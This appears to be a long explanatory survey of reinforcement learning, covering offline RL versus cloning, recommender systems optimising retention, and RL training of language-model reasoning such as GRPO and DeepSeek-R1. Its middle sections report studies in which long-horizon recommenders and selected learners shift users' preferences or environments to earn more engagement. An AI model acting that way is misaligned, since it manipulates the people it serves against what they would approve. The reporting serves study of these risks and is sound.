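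Tuning mattered a great deal, since untuned CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without any new trials, by checking its value estimates for signs of overfitting or underfitting. They gave cloning an advantage by testing it throughout training and reporting its best result, which requires new trials.

Other tasks gave mixed results. One group of tasks used human demonstrations with a simulated 24-joint hand, and another used recordings of a program controlling a four-legged robot in a maze.

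| Task | Cloning | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hand: hammer a nail | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Hand: open a door | 86.3% | 79.1% |
| Hand: twirl a pen | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Hand: pick up and move a ball | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium maze, same start | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, log with varied starts | 55.2% | 67.0% |
| Large maze, same start | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Large maze, log with varied starts | 1.3% | 5.1% |

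Cloning did better at opening the door, although each result is an average of only three training runs and the margins of error overlap. Varied starting positions helped CQL in the medium maze, as the theory predicts. Both methods failed almost completely in the large maze. The 5.1% figure has a margin of error of 6.9 points, so it is little evidence of success. A maze offers many chances to combine routes, but the values must stay accurate over a long path from the goal back to the start.

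### Cloning only the best recordings

One reply to these results is that cloning should use the rewards too. Filtered cloning copies only the recordings with the highest returns, like selecting the best tenth in the take-or-invest example. Return-conditioned cloning keeps all the recordings and trains a policy to predict the action from both the state and the return that followed. When engineers use the policy, they set the return input to a high value. *Decision Transformer*, by Chen and colleagues (2021), made this approach popular. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that several groups, including Chen's, had found cloning or filtered cloning better than offline reinforcement learning on some tasks.

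Filtering removes bad behaviour, which reduces C, but it also leaves fewer examples. If the best tenth of the recordings contains everything the robot needs, filtering may close most or all of the gap. It works less well when good parts occur in recordings that end badly.

We now add a third recording to the earlier example. In this recording, the robot goes from A to room E and immediately receives 0.5, which becomes the best return that any recording earned from A. The table also includes one-step improvement, a method between cloning and full Q-learning. It estimates the values of the behaviour in the log, then chooses the best action once.

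| Method | Action at A | Return from A |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all three recordings | B or E, equally often | 0.475 |
| Cloning the best two recordings | E | 0.5 |
| Return-conditioned cloning, asked for 0.5 | E | 0.5 |
| One-step improvement | E | 0.5 |
| Q-learning | B, then right | 0.9 |

Filtering discards the recording from A to B because it ended badly. Return-conditioned cloning could be given a target return of 0.9, but no recording from A reached that return, so the result would depend on how the network generalises.

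One-step improvement instead fails because it values each move as if the recorded behaviour continued afterwards. The recordings turn left and right equally often at B, so it values B at 0.5 and the move from A to B at 0.45, slightly less than going to E. It learns to turn right at B but doesn't recalculate the values for this better policy. If it did, B would be worth 1 and the move from A to B 0.9, and a second round would find the best route. Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can bring large gains in long tasks when each round still finds substantially better actions.

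They tested this on seven Atari games. The expert log contained one million steps from the end of another reinforcement learner's training. The noisy log contained half a million of these steps and half a million from early in training, when the learner still played badly. The scores below are normalised, and higher is better.

| Game | Cloning, expert log | Tuned CQL, expert log | One-step improvement, noisy log | CQL, noisy log |
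|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 41.1 | 80.2 | 29.8 | 157.5 |
| Breakout | 75.6 | 94.8 | 26.0 | 86.9 |
| Enduro | 78.7 | 127.0 | 68.6 | 149.0 |
| Pong | 109.8 | 105.8 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Q*bert | 121.5 | 98.5 | 106.1 | 88.7 |
| Seaquest | 63.2 | 85.3 | 22.5 | 125.0 |
| Space Invaders | 40.9 | 54.2 | 31.5 | 63.7 |

CQL beat one-step improvement on the same noisy data in five games, often by a wide margin. Cloning the expert worked best in Pong and Q*bert, so the choice of method depends on the game, even within Atari.

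### Why more data may not help on long tasks

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested whether much larger logs make value learning much better. It used up to one billion recorded steps, compared with the usual one to five million, on four difficult simulated tasks that included navigating mazes, solving puzzles and moving cubes. Standard offline methods improved little with more data and often levelled off far below full success. Larger networks and changes to the training settings did not solve the problem.

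The proposed explanation is that Q-learning estimates each value from another estimate, so if every update introduces a small systematic error, the errors can add up on the way back from the goal. A cloned policy is trained directly on the recorded actions, so its errors compound only when it acts, not during training.

The experimenters examined this with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with a correct action that moves the learner forward one state and a wrong action that sends it back to the start. The learner loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the end. The log covered all the states evenly, so exploration was not a problem.

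They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step returns. An n-step return adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

y = r₀ + g·r₁ + … + gⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + gⁿ · V(sₙ)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end passes through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start with one-step returns, but only 64 with 64-step returns. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total would be about 41 with one-step returns and 0.64 with 64-step returns. A wrong action at the first state adds only one step, so even a small difference between the errors for the two actions can reverse the choice.

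As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster with one-step learning than with 64-step learning. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate when the targets are themselves estimates. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all, although some untested setting might work.

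Longer returns have a drawback. In the example with rooms, a two-step return from A through B includes the recorded left turn into the dead end, so it gives the move to B a value of 0. Using longer returns to shorten the chain of estimates therefore assumes that short stretches of the log already contain good behaviour. Stitching can still occur between these stretches but not inside them.

### Choosing subgoals with SHARSA

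A long task can also make the policy itself hard to learn. In a large maze, the right first step towards a distant goal depends on the whole layout, while the right step towards the next corner is usually obvious. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* introduces a method called SHARSA that splits the decision in two:

1. A high-level policy learns by cloning to predict the state that the recordings reached n steps later, given the current state and the final goal. This state serves as a subgoal.
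2. A low-level policy learns by cloning to predict the next action, given the current state and the subgoal.
3. A value network learns, from n-step returns, how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal.
4. When the robot acts, the high-level policy proposes several subgoals, the value network picks the best, and the low-level policy supplies the action.

SHARSA is therefore mostly cloning, and uses values only to choose among subgoals that resemble those in the log. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses values to choose individual actions.

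The experiments changed the value horizon and the policy horizon separately. Adding n-step returns to an existing offline method greatly improved results on many tasks, with the network and the rest of the training objective unchanged. Dividing a cloned policy into two levels, without learning any values, helped on a different set of tasks. On one task with eight cubes, methods without subgoals had almost no success. Only SHARSA and its variant made real progress on all four tasks. They did not master all of them with a billion steps, and in some cases more data did not improve the result.

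SHARSA's value network, like one-step improvement, estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, not of the best possible behaviour. Replacing it with a method that tries to estimate the value of better behaviour did not improve results. On Atari, by contrast, one-step improvement did much worse than CQL. The tasks and data differ, so these findings don't directly contradict each other. Choosing a subgoal also covers many steps at once, which leaves fewer decisions for repeated rounds of improvement to correct.

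### Tasks where random play shows the best action

The number of steps in a task does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a better measure of difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner collects its own data. They tabulated every state, action and reward in 155 tasks without chance events: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 on small grid worlds. The tasks lasted between 10 and 200 steps.

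They could use these tables to calculate the exact value of every action, assuming all later actions were random. Always choosing the action with the highest value on this assumption was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. They then trained PPO, the policy-gradient method from the navigation experiment, for five million steps on each task.

| Is the best action under random play optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
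|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. When it succeeded, one round of improvement over random behaviour would usually have been enough, given accurate values.

To measure difficulty more generally, Laidlaw and colleagues defined a simple algorithm. At each step of the task, it tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A possible actions and a task of T steps, this takes

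T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It roughly measures how far ahead a learner must search systematically before random play can do the rest. It is different from the horizon 1/(1 − g), which is set by the discount factor.

If only one exact sequence of T actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about T. If each correct action adds 1 point regardless of the other actions, random play quickly shows which first action is better, so the effective horizon is short. It is just as short if the learner receives all the points at the end, so a delayed reward is not necessarily hard to learn from. The difficulty depends on whether one good action still makes a visible difference when the later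 actions are poor.

The Atari game Freeway has three possible actions at each step, and learning to play its first 50 steps might take about 10²⁵ steps of experience in the worst case. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which reduces the estimate to about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN (a form of Q-learning with a neural network) each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Across all the tasks each algorithm solved, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The best earlier measure reached 0.69 and 0.58. The new estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, compared with about 110,000 and 80,000 for the earlier measure.

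The effective horizon predicted the benefit of extra rewards for intermediate progress less reliably. Its correlation with the change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The earlier measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the task, which nobody has for a real robot. The analysis excludes chance events and continuous movements, and doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

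## Recommender systems: the next click and the user's return

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or articles to show each user. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, with YouTube as its example. A fast first stage picks a few hundred candidates from about 100 million videos. A neural network then scores each candidate by predicting how the user would respond, for example the chance of a click, and the system shows the videos with the highest scores. The users' responses become labels for the next round of training.

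A single-step classifier is trained to predict the user's immediate response to a video, so its score doesn't account for what the user will do tomorrow. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can use the same inputs but score each video by its expected return, which includes reward from later visits.

### Clicks today and clicks in total

Suppose a site shows each visitor one item a day, either sensational or useful. The choice affects both the chance of a click today and the chance that the visitor returns tomorrow. If the site always shows the same kind of item, with click chance c and return chance r, a visitor's expected total clicks V satisfy V = c + r·V, so V = c/(1 − r).

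| Item | Click chance | Return chance | Expected visits | Expected total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 0.30 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Useful | 0.20 | 0.90 | 10 | 2.0 |

Suppose a sensational item is more likely to get the next click, but a useful item leads to more clicks overall because users return. A click classifier ranks the sensational item first, while a learner that maximises total clicks ranks the useful one first, even if both make perfectly accurate predictions.

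This reversal requires a long horizon. If the designers also discount each day by a factor g, the total becomes c/(1 − g·r), and the two items' totals are equal at g = 0.91. With g = 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of ten days, the sensational item still leads by 1.07 to 1.05. With g = 0.95, the useful item leads by 1.38 to 1.25.

The difference is also hard to measure. On a site that always shows the sensational item, a return visit is worth 1.5 clicks. Showing the useful item once and then going back to the old policy would yield 0.20 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.55 clicks. One round of policy improvement would therefore choose the useful item, but the gain of 0.05 clicks is small compared with the variation between users. A reliable comparison would need about 20,000 users for each item.

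### Learning from another system's logs

A company can't train a new policy from scratch on its users, so it starts with logs from other recommenders. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a YouTube recommender this way in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions, which isn't true of actions logged from other systems.

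In a simulation of ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, the old system shows the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2% of the time. A new policy trained on that system's log without a correction shows each item in proportion to its reward times its share of the log. It shows the items with rewards of 5 and 6 most often, at 14% each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the old system and a maximum of 10.

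Importance weighting corrects for the old system's habits. It multiplies each update by the ratio of two probabilities:

update = ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) ) · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

π is the new policy, β is the old system and G is the return. If the old system shows an item 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 4% of the time, each logged example of that item counts four times. With this correction, the simulated policy learns to show the best item every time.

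The exact correction also multiplies by the ratios for all later actions. Multiplying twenty ratios of 1.5 gives a weight above 3,000, so a few users could dominate training. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the ratio for the current action, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance. They also cap this ratio at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced the time users spent watching by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their work with a correction that covers several steps.

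YouTube's logs came from several recommenders, so there was no record of β, the probability that the old systems would show a user a given item. Chen and colleagues estimated it by adding a second output to the same network and training that output as an ordinary classifier to predict which item the old systems had shown. Reweighting the logs can't make up for missing data on items that the old systems never showed, so the new recommender chose some of its suggestions at random from the more promising items.

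A further correction accounts for pages that show several items. If the system draws K items, an item with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training on this probability instead of π multiplies the update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. For K = 16, the multiplier is 13.8 when π is 1% and only 0.08 when π is 30%. An item that is likely to appear therefore gains little more probability, which leaves room for other good items.

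### Live tests on YouTube

Companies compare recommenders with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old system or the new one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on some randomly chosen recommendations raised watch time by 0.07%. Importance weighting did not significantly change watch time, but it increased the number of videos watched by 0.53% and nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most popular ranks. The correction for several items raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions against adding these effects, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

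In all these tests, the old and new systems used the same reward, which covered the following 4 to 10 hours. The benefit therefore came from correcting the data, not from looking further ahead.

Ie and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the planning horizon. Their method, SlateQ, avoids learning a separate value for each possible page, or slate, because there are too many. Even choosing 3 items out of 20 gives 1,140 slates. SlateQ assumes that the user clicks on at most one item, and that what happens next depends on that item. It can then value a slate by multiplying each item's chance of a click by its long-term value after a click, and adding the results.

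The first test of SlateQ used simulated users with limited time, where satisfying items used up less of it. A random recommender earned an average return of 159.2, a myopic one (which counts only the immediate reward) earned 166.3, and the best version of SlateQ earned 174.6.

A live test on YouTube replaced the immediate engagement score in the existing ranker with an estimate of long-term engagement. The network, its inputs and the ranker's other predictions stayed the same. The new score came from SARSA, a temporal-difference method that estimates values for the current policy, so each new version made one step of improvement over the last. Over three weeks, users in the test group consistently spent more time on the videos than users of the myopic system. This is good evidence that the longer objective itself made a difference, at least to engagement.

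### Rewarding the user's return

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, used the user's return as the reward. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) kept the existing models that predict likes, watching time and other immediate responses. Their policy chooses eight weights for combining these predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. The policy learns to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next.

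Returns are a noisy signal, since people also open the app because of a holiday or a news event. Cai and colleagues therefore divided the time until each return by its predicted value. They also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, and used immediate responses as an additional reward. The discount factor was 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions, which gives a horizon of about 20 sessions.

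In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, a simple version of the method that counted only the next return gave an average wait of 2.001 days before users came back. Raising the discount factor between sessions to 0.9 reduced the wait to 1.961 days. The complete method, which adds techniques for handling a noisy, delayed reward, reduced it to 1.892 days, so those techniques helped more than the longer horizon did.

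More recent deployments have used several long-term objectives. *RecoMind* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a greedy one-step policy, but only within a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that optimises the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. At Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) adds to the recommender a model of whether users return to their saved Pins on the same day or within a week.

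| Test | Control | Users or duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Ie and colleagues | Same network, immediate engagement | 3 weeks | Engagement up by roughly 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Automated search for ranking weights | Over 100 days | App opens +0.450%, daily users +0.2%, next-day retention +0.053% |
| Video platform, *RecoMind* | Greedy one-step policy | 40 million users | Videos watched +8.85%, watches of 10 seconds or more +15.81% |
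| Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Users without the new system | 20% of users, 2 months | Watching time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Users without the new system | About 12 million per group, 2 months | Clicks on revisited Pins +0.95% to +1.42% |

Most of these gains are around 1% or less, although even 0.02% of Kuaishou's users is a large number of people. The much larger gains for *RecoMind* concern activity within a session, and ten seconds is a low threshold for counting a video as satisfying. Only Ie and colleagues changed the horizon while keeping the network and inputs the same, so different changes may have contributed to the other results. Companies also choose which tests to publish.

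A short test may have to use a substitute for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports three- to four-week tests on 1.5% of the traffic to Pinterest's home page. One measure was the number of "successful sessions", which correlates with how many days people use the site. The correlation doesn't prove that a recommender that increases this number will also bring people back more often.

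### When it pays to change the user

In the example with two items, the user's tastes never changed. A third item, the start of a provocative series, does change them. A new viewer clicks on it with probability 0.20, but seeing it once raises the probability of clicking on later episodes to 0.50. The viewer returns each day with probability 0.80. From the second day on, a return visit and the visits that follow it yield an expected 0.50/(1 − 0.80) = 2.5 clicks, so the expected total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 2.5 = 2.2 clicks.

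The learner that preferred the useful item at 2.0 now prefers the series. A click classifier, which gives the first episode a score of 0.20, still shows the sensational item. The long-term objective rewards any change in the user that leads to more clicks, such as a new love of chemistry or more anger about politics, whether or not the user would approve of the change.

In SlateQ's simulation, consuming an item also usually increased a user's interest in its topic, and topics differed in quality. The long-term policy could therefore do better by shifting users' interests towards higher-quality topics. This seems harmless in the simulation, where the designers had defined quality in advance, but a real platform would usually measure engagement instead.

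Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a less benign case in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, with nearly all users starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited the items they expected to see. Users with preferences around 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences there. Carroll and colleagues used PPO to train both a myopic recommender and one with a long horizon.

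They scored the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences the users would have developed with a random recommender. They trained the penalised versions in the table on all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
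| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. It moved most users to one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

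The penalty made the long-horizon recommender much better by the other two standards but reduced its engagement by about 30%. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, initial preferences are a crude standard because people often change their tastes for good reasons.

A real platform cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from logs of what simulated users saw and chose. They then trained a penalised recommender against this model. Judged by users' true initial preferences, its recommendations scored 5.61, compared with 6.21 when training used the true user dynamics. The method still needs an assumption about how people choose between items. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase the recommender's reward. The results therefore show that a long-term objective can produce this behaviour,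 but not how often real recommenders do it.

### Classifiers also change what they predict

A model can change its environment without being trained to do so, as the myopic recommender does when it affects its users. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may therefore charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

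The biased coin example in "Performative Prediction" can describe clicks on sports videos. The model predicts that fans click with probability 0.5 + θ and other people with probability 0.5 − θ. The actual probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ for fans and 0.5 − μ − εθ for the others. Here μ is the original difference in taste, and ε measures how strongly the predictions influence users, for example by determining what appears on their pages. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

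1. Before the model has any influence, fans click 70% of the time, so the first model predicts 0.70.
2. Acting on this prediction raises the fans' click rate to 74%, and retraining raises the prediction to 0.74.
3. The next rounds give 0.748 and then 0.7496, approaching 0.75. At that point, the fans click 75% of the time and retraining changes nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In general, retraining in this example settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε). Other people's click rate has fallen from 30% to 25%, so the two groups have moved apart, although nothing in the training rewarded the model for separating them.

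A learner whose objective included its own influence would choose θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) instead. It would predict 0.83 for fans, whose true click rate would then be 0.77. This overestimates their click rate, but making the prediction moves that rate further from 0.5, which makes their clicks easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

Each round of ordinary training treats the data as fixed, so the gradient does not reward a classifier for making users more predictable, even though this would lower its loss in later rounds. Both a classifier and a long-term policy can change users, but only the policy's objective directly rewards this.

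Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist when the influence is stronger. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably regularised retraining can still converge in direction when the data contain a stable signal, however strong the model's influence. But convergence only means that the predictions fit the users as they are after the model has influenced them, whether or not that influence left them better off.

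### How retraining and selection can reward influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learner with a short-term objective could still learn to give up immediate reward to change its environment for later gain. In one test, the learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more immediately, but cooperating added a full point to the reward at the next step. Always cooperating earned 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect, and policy-gradient learners did.

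The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains several learners, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their learning rates. A learner that happened to cooperate raised its own later rewards, so it was more likely to be copied. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating even though each one's objective still counted only the immediate reward.

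A prediction task gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both was best for the current step. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step. Learners did not exploit this effect under ordinary training, but under population-based training they often made larger errors at the current step, which made later predictions easier.

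Learning from one's own data can have this effect even without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 on the cooperation task, and in three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came after cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection came after defection and earned −0.5. It could not see its previous action, so it credited its current action with the previous one's effect.

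Retraining a click classifier could lead to the same mistake. If a site has shown the provocative series for weeks, most of the logged views come from people whose click chance has risen to 0.50. A classifier that doesn't know what each user has seen will estimate a click chance near 0.50 and recommend the series to newcomers, ahead of the sensational item at 0.30. Adding each user's history to the input would remove this particular error, since the classifier could learn that a newcomer's click chance is only 0.20.

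Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with a classifier as its recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Ordinary training alone changed both users' interests and the mix of users. Selecting among 20 classifiers by accuracy improved predictions, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

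One possible remedy is to move the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner invests in one copy, another learner gets the benefit. This worked well in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Companies also select between models when they launch whichever version does best in an A/B test. If the test measures retention, this selection favours models that keep users coming back, even when their training loss contains only clicks. The selection pressure is probably weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where larger populations and more frequent selection made the behaviour more common. Still, many click-based systems already have a long-term objective of this kind. Even the control in Kuaishou's test used ranking weights chosen by trying different values and keeping those with the best results.

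## Language-model reasoning: copying solutions and being rewarded for correct ones

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far, then draws one. This makes it a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, for example to solve problems in mathematics or programming.

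Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses questions with finished solutions. For a question x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the model minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss with one label per token, so SFT is behavioural cloning of whoever wrote the solutions. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only questions and a program that checks answers. The model writes whole solutions, and the program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

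Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the given solution adds 340 and 68 to get 408. A model that tends to calculate 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17 would also get 408, but SFT makes that method less likely because its tokens differ from the labels. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods equally, but its feedback is coarser than SFT's. If the model miscalculates 17 × 4 as 64 and answers 404, the whole solution gets 0, including the correct steps.

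### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many reasoning models learn with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe it as follows:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward r.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group to get an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
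4. Training raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
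|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, whereas PPO gets its baseline from a second network that estimates values. A rare success has a large weight, but a group with no successes provides no signal. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 solutions contain no correct one.

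The algorithm also limits each update in two ways. A clipping rule removes the benefit of raising a solution's probability beyond 1 + ε times what it was when the model wrote the solution. A small penalty applies when the model moves far from a reference copy of itself.

### One long episode or one large decision

A solution can run to thousands of tokens, with no reward until the end. Seen token by token, this is a task with a very long horizon. But nothing outside the text changes while the model writes, and the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The whole solution can therefore also count as a single action, as in a contextual bandit. (Tasks with tools and many turns are different, because the model's actions then affect files or web pages.)

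Both descriptions lead to the same policy gradient because, without discounting, every token has the same return, and the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole solution. GRPO doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the reward, just as AlphaGo's policy training didn't identify which moves won a game.

The reward still makes the model account for consequences later in the text. Checking a calculation uses tokens and earns no reward by itself, but it can make the final answer more likely to be right. If a model made one serious mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, about 61% of its 5,000-token solutions would contain no mistake. If it learned to notice and correct half its mistakes, about 78% would contain no uncorrected one. SFT teaches a model to correct its mistakes only if the example solutions include such corrections.

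### DeepSeek-R1: training without example solutions

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the results of applying GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek rewarded the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 updates, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, 16 per question.

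The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also became much longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative methods, although this training included no examples of either.

However, the base model had already been trained on such reasoning. Guo and colleagues note that its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

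R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to the base model and alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, starting with SFT on thousands of conversational examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For the next round of SFT, the model wrote new solutions and the developers kept the best. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, reports that this round used about 800,000 samples, including material unrelated to reasoning.

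| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Programming contests (rating) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on selected solutions and other data | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
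| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced high mathematics scores with or without SFT beforehand, while SFT on only a few thousand examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. Those examples also raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, most of the way to the scores reached with reinforcement learning. The stages used different questions and amounts of computation, so the table doesn't show which method is better with equal resources.

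### New rules for a familiar task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule. Further tests kept the rules the same but changed the colour of the cards or the city.

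| Test after the change | Shared start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, though by only 3 to 4 percentage points with new card values, while SFT made them all worse. The 1.3% accuracy with new direction words is so low that the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

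Reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT the model had already had. It failed completely without the initial SFT, because the base model's answers rambled and left the checker with nothing to score. A model that had had too much SFT kept applying the old rule even after reinforcement learning.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a similar contrast when they trained two base models on mathematics, using the same data for both methods. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on everyday common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT, but only to 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

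### Longer training and better examples

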